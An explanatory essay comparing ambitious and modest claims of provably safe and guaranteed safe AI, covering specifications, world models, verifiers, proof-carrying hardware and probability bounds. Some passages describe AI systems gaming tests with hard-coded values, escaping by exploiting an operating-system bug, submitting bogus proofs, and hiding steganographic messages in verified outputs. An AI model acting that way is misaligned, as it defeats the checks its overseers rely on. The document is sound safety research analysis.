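# Provably safe and guaranteed safe AI: the ambitious and the modest claims

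## What do provably safe and guaranteed safe AI propose?

Provably safe AI and guaranteed safe AI are two closely related proposals that developers deploy powerful AI systems only with mathematical guarantees about what those systems will do. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that AI programs, and the hardware beneath them, run only if they carry proofs that they obey human requirements. A year later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined a wider family of approaches, guaranteed safe AI (GS AI), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into a similar programme, which it describes on the page *Safeguarded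 AI*.

### Testing some cases, proving all of them

Both proposals rest on formal verification, in which an engineer writes a requirement in mathematical language and then proves that a mathematical description of the program meets it in every case the description allows. Testing an addition program on ten thousand pairs of numbers, by contrast, leaves infinitely many pairs untested. A proof covers those too, because it is based on how the program works rather than on a sample of its answers.

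Tegmark described a toy case of this kind in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network had learned addition from examples, and an automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

The gap between tests and proofs matters most when someone is looking for a case the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users bypassed its safety precautions within a day. An AI can also tailor its output to the tests. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an AI-written C compiler that contained hard-coded values solely to satisfy its test suite.

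De Moura, who created the programming language and proof checker Lean, gives an example of a proved statement in the same essay. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data, at every compression level, for any input smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, but by June 2026 the project's website, Lean (2026), carried a version in which the user sets the limit. A proof covers only the requirement someone wrote down, and this one doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so two programs that merely copied their input would satisfy it.

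### Specification, world model, verifier, certificate

For an AI that acts in the world, that requirement is the safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects of the system are acceptable. The zlib theorem relates a program's inputs to its outputs, so it can be stated without a theory of the outside world. A requirement that a machine never injure anyone is harder because it concerns what happens after the output has left the computer. Verifying that a system meets it takes a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.

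A verifier then checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and determines how strong that assurance is. In the most demanding case, it produces a proof certificate, a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it.

The idea of checking a proof from an untrusted source is older than both proposals. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, a 1996 paper by the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee, showed how the core of an operating system could safely run a program from a supplier it doesn't trust. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches to the program a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof before running the program, without needing cryptography or a trusted third party. Necula and Lee called this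 proof-carrying code. With an AI as the supplier, the procedure runs as follows.

1. People settle the specification and the world model, and keep both where the AI cannot alter them.
2. The AI submits an output (a program, a plan, a design) along with a proof that this output meets the specification relative to the model.
3. The checker goes through the proof and confirms that every step follows from the previous ones by a permitted rule.
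4. A gatekeeper, meaning a checking system that lets an AI's outputs take effect only if they pass verification, releases the output or withholds it.

The check does not depend on the AI's honesty. If a deceptive system submits a bogus proof, some step in it will not follow, and the checker will reject it. The checker can be small because checking a proof is routine, even though finding one can be extremely hard. Dalrymple and colleagues put the minimum at a few hundred lines of code. The proof-carrying code system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* relies on fewer than 2,700 lines, and de Moura gives a figure of a few thousand for a system like Lean. Programmers have also independently rewritten Lean's checker in other languages, so that one version can catch another's mistakes.

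People must still trust the checker, the specification, the world model, and the match between the system proved safe and the one that runs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the British programme, Nora Ammann raises the last point, saying that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them. Another drawback is that the gatekeeper has to block every plan that lacks a valid proof, including safe plans for which the AI cannot find one.

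### A robot near a staircase

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, starting at cell 0, and a staircase leads down from cell 10. The safety specification is that the robot never reaches cell 10. The robot's control rule permits a forward command only from cell 7 or lower. In the world model, a forward command moves the robot at most one cell, and the robot does not advance without a command.

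One can prove that the robot never passes cell 8. It starts at cell 0. From cell 7 or lower, a command can move it at most one cell further, to cell 8 at most. At cell 8, the rule forbids a command, so the robot stays there. Since this reasoning applies at every moment, the robot is always at cell 8 or lower. The proof covers every possible sequence of commands, including those chosen to make the robot fall, as long as something enforces the rule.

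Then somebody mops the floor. The robot is at cell 7, where a forward command is permitted. Its wheels slide, and it travels three cells to cell 10 and falls down the stairs. The proof is still valid. It showed that the robot never passes cell 8 if each command moves it at most one cell, and that condition is false on a wet floor.

An engineer who had thought of wet floors could have written into the world model that a forward command moves the robot at most three cells. The verifier would then have rejected the control rule, because the robot could slide from cell 7 to the stairs at cell 10. A stricter rule that allows forward moves only from cell 6 or lower would pass, because the robot could get no further than cell 9. On a dry floor, however, the robot would stop at cell 7, short of where it could safely go. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of deliberate pessimism where it is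 feasible. It protects only against hazards the engineer anticipated, and a slide of four cells from cell 6 would still put the robot on the stairs.

They also suggest other defences. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check during operation whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup takes over if they do not. A slip sensor would save the robot if the first slide happened at cell 2, but at cell 7 it would detect the slide too late. One can also calculate how much the model's errors weaken the guarantee, provided one knows a limit on how likely they are. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one chance in a thousand per command and eight commands, that is about 99.2 per cent.

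### What a guarantee can be about

"Proving an AI safe" can mean quite different things, depending on what the proof describes.

It may describe the AI's own behaviour. For the robot, this would be a proof that the controlling AI never issues a forward command from cell 8 or beyond, whatever its sensors report. Nobody knows how to prove any behavioural property of real interest for a large neural network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a popular software-testing library calls the weights of such models, the billions of learned numbers that determine what they do, completely intractable to reason about. Tegmark and Omohundro largely concede the point. They expected that the powerful systems people eventually deploy with proofs would mostly not be neural networks, and hoped that AI could extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as verifiable code,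 as in the addition example.

A guarantee may instead concern a single output. The AI could propose the plan "forward five times from cell 2" and attach a proof that, under the one-cell model, the plan ends no further than cell 7. The AI can remain a black box, because each new plan will need its own proof. The zlib result is of this type, since it is about a compression library and not the AI that wrote it.

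The proof may also cover the software and hardware around the AI instead of the AI itself. For the robot, an engineer would verify that a filter in the motor controller discards every forward command issued when the robot is in cell 8 or beyond. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, took this approach with PocketFlow, a small software framework through which a language model can take actions. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action on a fixed list, in any order, for any reason. They proved that whatever it returns, the framework produces only effects that the policy allows, so the result holds however capable or hostile the model is. The result depends on every outside effect passing through the framework, and Moon and Varshney state that it does not cover faults in the operating system or the hardware. It also does not cover truthfulness, so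 a permitted message can still contain a lie.

The wet floor affects some of these guarantees more than others. The filter still discards commands as its proof requires, because the proof covers only commands. But "no forward command takes effect at cell 8" no longer implies "the robot does not fall". Every claim about outcomes in the world relies on an inference like this, whichever object the proof describes.

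### Two readings

People who speak of provable or guaranteed safety may have either of two claims in mind.

The ambitious reading is that proofs can rule out, or almost rule out, catastrophic harm by highly capable AI in the physical world. People could then run such systems, even hostile ones, without having to trust them.

The modest claim is that formal methods can give guarantees that are partial, probabilistic or limited to a narrow domain. Each guarantee is conditional on stated assumptions and does not establish that they are true.

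Tegmark and Omohundro mostly made the ambitious claims. They presented their approach as the only one that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). The definition that Dalrymple and colleagues published in 2024 allows both ambitious and modest claims, since it accepts a proof for all inputs, a bound on the probability of failure, or even weaker assurances.

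### Timeline

- **September 2023.** Tegmark and Omohundro published *Provably safe systems*.
- **Early 2024.** ARIA published the original thesis of Safeguarded AI, under the direction of David Dalrymple. The plan was to build a gatekeeper for other AI systems and to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that, as ARIA put it, people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.
- **May 2024.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* appeared, with its framework of world model, specification and verifier.
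- **August 2024.** A long critique took aim at both papers. It held that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world, and that strong guarantees against the main AI threats were therefore not to be expected in the near term.
- **November 2025.** The British programme called off its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably supply most of the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to verification tools.
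- **Early 2026.** ARIA dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as technical adviser.
- **May 2026.** Ammann published the revised thesis. It judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aims instead at making society more resilient, beginning with verified software for security-critical systems.

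## What did the strongest statements promise?

Tegmark and Omohundro assumed that a hostile AI, or a person using one, would attack every safeguard. They argued that careful companies could not prevent this alone, because AI models spread beyond their developers' control. When Meta let academic researchers use one of its language models, somebody leaked the weights within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. In *Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a talk four months before the paper, Omohundro argued that existing methods of training a model to behave as people want were too "soft" to give "hard" guarantees. The paper's plan therefore puts the safeguards in the machines an AI would need to do harm, so that safety doesn't rely on the AI behaving well.

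### Hardware that refuses

Tegmark and Omohundro extended proof-carrying code from software to physical machines. They call a device that provably meets a formal specification "provably compliant hardware." Their examples include a lock that opens only for a correct key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that runs only programs that come with a proof.

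A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal condition before it allows an action. It is modeled on the smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out a transaction once set conditions hold. A drone's contract might require its owner's digital signature and a proof that the flight path avoids buildings before the motors start. Provable meta-contracts govern changes to other contracts, for instance by requiring a vote. Someone who breaks a legal contract may have to answer for it in court, but Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that it would be physically impossible for a machine to break a provable contract. They compared running a forbidden program on such hardware to building a perpetual motion machine.

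One application in the paper, throttled AI, works like this:

1. A manufacturer builds GPUs that run only while they receive a steady supply of digital tokens.
2. A regulator issues tokens to projects it has approved, and each token soon expires.
3. If the regulator stops issuing them, every AI system that depends on those GPUs shuts down.

The proof would concern the chip's token check, so nobody would need to prove anything about the AI.

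They wanted to secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains. Omohundro expected the first contracts to be mostly digital versions of existing rules, such as the US Centers for Disease Control's rules for biohazard labs.

The scheme needs every maker of powerful hardware to take part. The paper calls for global standards and compares them to drug approval, except that the hardware itself would enforce them. In his later essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argued that provable contracts could replace liability law, which would fail against an AGI able to hide its origins. Whoever writes the rules for all the world's powerful computers would hold a great deal of power. The risk of totalitarianism was one topic of *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, whose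 president is Tegmark.

### Who would write the proofs

Engineers had verified an entire operating system core by hand, but Tegmark and Omohundro called the effort gargantuan. They divided the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People would keep control of the specification, with AI's help, and AI would do the rest.

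The optimism behind the strongest statements came from treating proof as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so splitting a proof into parts makes the search far smaller. If finding a proof of length 2*n* means searching 2²ⁿ candidates, finding two proofs of length *n* means searching only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For *n* = 20, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion, provided the searcher guesses the right intermediate statement.

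This part of the forecast has held up well. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI could prove that existing programs met their specifications in 96 per cent of test cases, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof from a specification alone, it succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in Dafny, 44 per cent in the programming language Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

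Much of what AI can do is encoded in neural networks, where it is hard to inspect. Tegmark and Omohundro argued that networks are powerful because of how they learn. Small changes to a network's weights change its error smoothly, so it is always possible to calculate which way to adjust them during training. After training, they argued, ordinary code could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently, and people could verify that code.

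Someone still has to extract the algorithm from the network. The network itself might write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes an equation for a falling stone. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, and the paper acknowledges that the ability may require AGI-level intelligence. In that case, the method would become available only after people had built AGI, which some researchers think is too late. Alternatively, another AI could examine the network from outside using mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal parts compute.

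In the 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted. If so, extraction would work best on the systems that are most dangerous to run unverified. Someone must still run those systems, because training a network means running it. If GPUs ran only proof-carrying programs, training would need either an exemption or a proof that nothing can escape from a training run.

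### Never lies, never escapes

The boldest promise, from Tegmark and Omohundro, concerns the AI itself. They wrote that anyone who wants to be sure that their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and never run a version that doesn't provably obey them. They also wrote that proof-carrying AGI on compliant hardware could eliminate misuse, and that provable contracts might completely eliminate social dilemmas, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off cooperating.

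Proving that an AI never lies requires a mathematical definition of a lie, which the paper doesn't supply. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) offers a related definition, under which a system is safe if every answer it gives is correct, though it may decline to answer. This rules out honest mistakes as well as lies, but a system could meet the definition and still mislead people by what it leaves out. The main theorem of *Limitations* is that a system that is safe in this sense, and that people assume to be safe, must fail on some problems that a human can easily and provably solve.

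The claim to be the only path has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that no other path guarantees safety. This is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee, and it leaves open whether the approach is feasible. Later in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro made the stronger claim that their approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. This is a prediction that requires every alternative to fail. They then asked whether human survival was worth spending $1 trillion or $50 trillion, in a world economy of about $105 trillion a year.

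### A bioweapon attack, stage by stage

To show what they had in mind, Tegmark and Omohundro took a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. A terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus and plan its manufacture, hires a laboratory to make it, disperses it from AI-controlled drones and spreads its message with AI accounts on social media. They proposed a check at every stage:

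| Stage | Safeguard | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An AI designs the virus | The AI produces only designs that are provably safe for humans | Human biology |
| A data centre runs the AI | GPUs run only programs certified as safe | The certificate, and what "safe" means in it |
| A factory supplies the GPUs | The factory sells none without provable safety checks | The design and manufacture of the chips |
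| A laboratory makes the DNA | The synthesis machine needs a proof of safety to operate | What the DNA could do in the world |
| Drones disperse the virus | Drones need a proof of safety to fly | The flight, and also the cargo |
| AI accounts spread the message | Accounts need proof that a human is behind them | A credential, which its owner could lend to an AI |

These statements use the word "proof" for very different things. A GPU can check a certificate by calculation alone. Showing that something is "provably safe for humans" would require a world model that covers how a new virus behaves in the body, and the guarantee for the DNA machine requires much the same knowledge.

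Having several layers helps, since the terrorists must get past each safeguard on their route. But some are easy to avoid, because a person can release a virus without a drone, and the attack kills people whether or not anyone hears the message. The remaining safeguards are the controls on computing and the checks on design and synthesis, and a proof for those checks would have to deal with biology. The terrorists could also avoid the synthesis check by using an old machine that lacks it.

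### The argument from a superintelligent adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro had a general argument for demanding proof everywhere:

1. Hostile people or hostile AIs will have highly capable AI at their disposal.
2. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a hostile one will exploit it.
4. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is physically impossible.
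5. Other evidence of safety is unreliable, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs.
6. Only an explicit, checked proof is therefore enough.

The claim that every unprovable property can be violated draws on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every structure that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro added that computers have finitely many states. The conclusion is correct for a fully described computer, because one could list every state the machine can reach. If the list includes a forbidden state, the property can be violated. Otherwise, the complete list is a proof that the property holds.

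The list can be too long to check item by item. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and so 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Shorter proofs often exist. For the robot near the staircase, a few sentences about cell 8 covered every possible sequence of commands. But nothing ensures that a short proof exists or that anyone will find it, so a system may be safe even though nobody ever proves it.

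Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proved in *(AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI systems while never passing an unsafe one, never rejecting a safe one and always finishing in a feasible time. This limit holds even when hardware is finite.

This doesn't rule out the proposal, because engineers can choose systems that they know how to verify. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, gives a simple example. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is dangerous, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is quite predictable. However, people would have to give up safe systems that nobody knows how to prove safe. If those are also the most capable systems, competitors will be tempted to run them anyway.

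The next claim, that a powerful adversary will find any flaw that exists, is too strong to hold for the proposal's own components. Provable contracts rely on cryptographic signatures, which can always be forged by guessing the signing key, because the key has finitely many digits. Cryptographers accept this because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and no attacker has the time or computing power to try enough of them. If that is good enough for the contracts, the existence of a flaw does not by itself show that a system is unsafe.

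A lock proved correct still won't keep intruders out if its code is easy to guess. The paper mentions that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. Verified software would have accepted that code, because its specification required it to.

### From the model to the world

Tegmark made the claim about physical impossibility most plainly in the December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*. Tegmark said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and used "provable" in the strong sense of "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics", not the weaker sense of persuading a judge.

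That is more than a proof alone can show. Let *M* be the set of all courses of events that the model allows, and *W* the set of those that can really happen. The proof shows that *M* contains no catastrophe. This guarantees the same of *W* only if *W* lies entirely within *M*, meaning that the model leaves out nothing that can happen. On the wet floor, the robot's three-cell slide was in *W* but not in *M*. People can find out whether *W* lies within *M* only by studying the world.

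*Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* (Mayer, 2023) gives an example with a deliberate adversary. Someone proves that an AI program will halt within a day and then runs it. The program exploits a bug in the operating system, rewrites itself and keeps running. The proof was about the original program, and its model of the system did not include the bug. Omohundro later raised the same danger in hardware, citing Rowhammer, an attack that repeatedly accesses some memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip.

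These cases show that the argument from a superintelligent adversary also counts against its own conclusion. The argument relies on an opponent capable enough to find whatever the engineers have missed, which is a good reason to distrust tests. But engineers can also miss things when they write the world model, and the same opponent will look for those.

One answer is to base the model on physics, which no adversary can change. But the laws of physics allow pandemics, and they allow someone to open a throttled GPU and bridge the circuit that checks for tokens. A proof that harm is physically impossible therefore also needs a correct description of the particular device, its surroundings and what an attacker can do to it. Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise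 the laws. This seems a smaller problem than getting the description of the device wrong, because physicists can predict very accurately how matter behaves under everyday conditions, while a factory can produce a faulty chip at any time.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly recognised this. They called for precise models of the hardware and of the adversary's capabilities, and conceded that an attacker who expends enough energy can probably destroy any device. They proposed that the device detect the attack and erase its cryptographic keys, so that the attacker could disable the machine but not control it. They wanted proof that it would detect every physically possible attack. They also noted that an attacker could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable equipment.

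### The easier problems

Alongside these promises, Tegmark and Omohundro listed problems that they considered unsolved but much easier, because people can specify them well. These included proving that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, securing blockchains against theft, controlling what private information a system reveals, and verifying the software of critical infrastructure. Some readers thought the work premature while nobody could formalise "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro replied that such results would be big wins for AI safety on their own. None of them requires a definition of harm, and each could succeed even if the larger plan failed.

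The paper ends with thirteen research directions, several of which concern assumptions behind the strong promises. One is a framework for provably compliant hardware, which would require working out how far a physical device can depart from its mathematical description and turning that into practical limits on the device's behaviour. The paper also calls for sensors that can detect with extremely high confidence when the hardware is under attack, and for methods of proving that the probability of an undesirable outcome stays below a set limit.

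Tegmark's December 2023 talk also moved from a stronger claim to a weaker one within a few minutes. Tegmark first spoke of harm that physics makes impossible, then proposed a law that would ban AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least". He compared this to the rules for medicines, whose makers must state what percentage of patients will suffer side effects.

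## How weak can a guarantee be and still count as guaranteed safe?

The 2024 framework from Dalrymple and colleagues doesn't say how small the probability of harm must be for an AI system to count as guaranteed safe. It defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can use a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over many, and the same is true of specifications. A law that requires quantitative safety bounds would also have to specify how good those bounds must be.

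The paper's history helps to explain this breadth. Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark and others realised at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that their separate research plans were converging, co-author Ben Goldhaber recalled in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The position paper grew out of the *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024), held in Berkeley that April, and its first version appeared three weeks later. Nora Ammann, another co-author, said in the same episode that the paper focuses on what the approaches share, while individual authors differ on how to build the parts.

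### The definition in symbols

Let π be the AI's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses actions. Given π, the world model supplies a set D(π) of probability distributions over possible courses of events. If the engineers know the odds, the set contains just one distribution. Often they face Knightian uncertainty, to which they can attach no single probability, and then the set contains every distribution they can't exclude. The specification picks out a set *S* of acceptable courses of events. In the simplest case, the verifier tries to establish that

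P(*S*) ≥ 1 − δ for every P in D(π),

where δ is the largest probability of failure that the guarantee permits.

Suppose the robot from the staircase example stands at cell 7, on a floor that may be wet, and its policy is to move forward once and stop. The engineers know only that the probability of a slide to the stairs is at most 1 per cent. The set then contains a distribution for every value from 0 to 1 per cent, and the best available guarantee has δ = 0.01. If they know nothing about the floor, the range runs up to 100 per cent, and the guarantee is mathematically correct but worthless.

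With δ = 0, the guarantee is a proof that failure has zero probability within the model. With δ at one in a million, it is a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure, relative to the model, cannot exceed one in a million. The definition also allows asymptotic guarantees, which establish that an estimate will become correct as data or computation grows without limit, but not how accurate it is at any finite point.

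The proposal does not require a failure rate of zero, as Martinez Suñe pointed out to a critic who had read it that way. The specification can set a probability limit, for instance by requiring that a chemical plant have less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaking per year.

A valid proof that an AI controller has at most a 40 per cent chance of blacking out a power grid would also be a quantitative safety guarantee, though nobody would want that controller. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ammann treated the acceptable level of risk as something for society to decide, separately from the technical work. Her model was civil engineering. In the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers today can state that a given bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in a decade, provided nobody loads it beyond a certain weight. That weight limit is part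 of the guarantee, just as the world model is for an AI.

### Three scales of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 5: the guarantee holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: no specification | 7: everything people want, in every context |
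| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 10: full formal proof |

A level 1 world model is a black-box simulator learned from data. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, which describe what would happen under different interventions. People can test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human experts to fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Ammann associated this level with Tegmark and Omohundro, and thought it might be feasible for hardware components such as tamper-proof chips.

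A specification at the top of the scale would formalise human values as a whole. Ammann rejected that aim in a later essay, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, and proposed specifying the states a particular system must not enter. The system's task can be specified separately. Even a short list of forbidden states can be hard to get right. Goldhaber gave the example of a self-driving car that must not cross a double yellow line, except when it has to swerve around a person in the road.

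Together, the three highest levels would be a proof that an AI does everything people want, in every context and every possible world. No system could meet that standard, because in some conceivable worlds every available action ends in harm. Software can get close to the top of one scale by staying low on another. For example, the zlib theorem does not depend on the weather or human biology, but its specification covers only one property of a compression library. Ammann expected engineers to mix levels, using the most rigorous methods where a domain allows them and wider margins for uncertainty elsewhere.

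The weakest combination that fits the wording of the definition is much less impressive. Suppose a warehouse operator trains a neural network to simulate the warehouse, specifies only that the AI must not cause collisions, and estimates how often it does by running the simulation many times. With more runs, this estimate converges to the true probability within the simulator. The operator then has a black-box world model, a specification and a converging estimate, which together meet the definition if it is read literally, though most engineers would call this testing in simulation.

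### Level 6 or level 8?

Dalrymple and colleagues place asymptotic guarantees at level 6 of the verifier scale, but they write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. An approach can therefore count as guaranteed safe without giving what they consider a strong guarantee.

The difference matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that, in the warehouse simulator, the AI causes a fatal collision once in ten million runs. After 100,000 runs, there is a 99 per cent chance that the operator has seen no fatal collisions and estimates their probability as zero. With enough runs the estimate will approach the true value, but the operator has to decide today whether to switch the system on. If the runs are independent, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below about 3 in 100,000. Convergence alone does not provide such a bound from a finite sample.

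Dalrymple's own research programme set its minimum between the two levels. Its plan at first covered only sound bounds. In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* widened the work on AI systems to include "merely asymptotic" guarantees, provided they incorporate adversarial training, in which an opponent searches for cases where the system fails so that the system can learn from them. ARIA equated the new range with levels 7 to 9. The added condition addresses the warehouse problem, since an opponent that searches for fatal collisions should find one sooner than random runs would. But it does not quantify the risk of collisions that the opponent missed.

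The broad definition is defensible as a description of a research field, because work on level 6 methods may lead to level 8 methods and it makes sense to discuss them together. But a buyer or regulator learns very little from the label "guaranteed safe" on a finished product unless they are also given the verifier's level, the value of δ and the world model.

### When the model is wrong

All these levels describe assurance relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model itself with the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the robot, the result was about 99.2 per cent over eight commands. Over longer runs it is much lower, unless the error rate per step is tiny.

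| Error per step, ε | Steps, *n* | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − *n*ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.368 | 0 |

A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time supports a guarantee of only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster over a thousand steps. The system may well do better, because the calculation treats every error as a disaster, but nobody has proved that it will.

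The formula also assumes that the error rate at each step is at most ε *given that no error has happened so far*. The probability of getting through all *n* steps is the probability of no error at step 1, times the probability of no error at step 2 given none at step 1, and so on. Each factor is at least 1 − ε only if this assumption holds. An average error rate of ε per step isn't enough. Suppose a fault strikes every machine exactly once in its first thousand steps, at a random step. At any given step one machine in a thousand errs, so ε is 0.001 and the formula gives a 0.368 probability of getting through all thousand steps without an error. The true probability is 0, because every machine errs once.

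The last column of the table gives a bound that still holds in this case. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the error probabilities at each step, which is at most *n*ε, so the probability of no error is at least 1 − *n*ε, however the errors are related. When *n*ε is small, the two bounds are nearly equal and the extra assumption makes little difference. Once *n*ε reaches 1, the safer bound is zero or less and gives no guarantee.

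Long deployments therefore need extremely small error rates. An AI that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. To guarantee 99 per cent safety over that year, ε must be no more than about 3 in ten billion. Showing this by observation alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take some 9.5 billion independent steps without an error. One machine would need 300 years to complete them. Three hundred machines could do it in a year, provided that they didn't share the same faults and that conditions stayed the same afterwards.

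Conditions will not stay the same if somebody is trying to cause an error. Suppose the model is wrong in one situation out of a million, and ordinary use brings up each situation equally often, so the measured error rate is one in a million. An attacker who knows about that situation can create it every time, and for the victims the error rate is 100 per cent. To cover attackers, ε would have to hold for every situation they can bring about, and no amount of ordinary driving or warehouse work can establish that.

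The AI itself can have the same effect without being hostile. If it searches many plans for one that passes verification and scores well, it will tend to favour plans that look better in the model than they are in reality. Ammann argued on the podcast that tests on known cases are insufficient partly because a powerful AI will push the world into situations nobody foresaw. This is a good argument against relying on tests, and it applies equally to an error rate measured before the AI arrived.

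Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited time only, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This makes the proofs easier, since the model has to cover less of the future, but it doesn't by itself raise the overall guarantee. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a guarantee of 0.905, give the same overall guarantee of 0.368 as one period of 1,000 steps. That number rises only if people use the pauses between periods to correct the model or to stop the system when something looks wrong.

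Ammann's essay describes the black-box simplex architecture, which builds such a stop into every step. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious backup. Before each step, the system checks whether the backup could still bring it to safety a moment later. If not, the backup takes over. The advanced controller therefore never needs a proof covering a long period, but the backup must be reliable and the check still relies on the model. On a wet floor, the robot could pass the check at cell 7 because the model would wrongly show that it could stop in time.

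### What a verified output can still carry

An output that meets its specification can also do things the specification doesn't cover. For example, a plan for running a factory might contain a hidden message for a person or another AI. This is known as steganography, and a check on factory safety would not detect it.

Ammann proposes a second proof, showing that the solution is the only one that meets the requirements. The AI can then only give that solution or refuse, a choice that conveys a single bit of information. Where requiring uniqueness is too strict, one can limit the number of acceptable answers instead. A free choice among 1,024 equally good plans conveys at most 10 bits. However, these limits apply to each request. A thousand one-bit answers could add up to 125 bytes, enough for a short sentence, if someone knew how to decode them.

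Even a correct solution will affect people by working. A commenter on an online summary by Dalrymple and colleagues considered the aim that a system influence people's minds only by achieving the agreed goals. The commenter objected that a malicious superintelligence could still manipulate people indirectly, and that something called "Guaranteed safe" should offer more assurance than this.

The essay limits how capable the AI systems that the approach is meant to contain can be. They may be capable enough to exploit human psychology, copy themselves onto other computers or do research on their own, but they must not be able to discover and exploit new physical principles purely by computation. This adversary is considerably weaker than the one Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined, which was limited only by mathematics and physics. The limit is also hard to check, since people would have to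 know in advance what an AI could not discover.

### From code translation to the climate

The paper's worked examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, and include self-driving cars and machines that synthesise nucleic acids. The same definition covers all of them, but the work involved differs enormously.

For code translation, the natural specification is that the new program behaves as the old one did. The world model can then be little more than a precise account of what instructions do in the two programming languages, which people designed. The guarantee would be strong but narrow, because a perfect translation would also preserve the old program's flaws, such as giving every visitor access to the payroll.

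A guarantee about stabilising the climate would require models of the atmosphere, the oceans, and how governments and companies respond to the AI's proposals. People would have to agree on a specification, including which regions may get drier so that others stay cool. Short verification periods would offer little protection, because an intervention's effects may take decades to appear, long after anyone could withdraw it.

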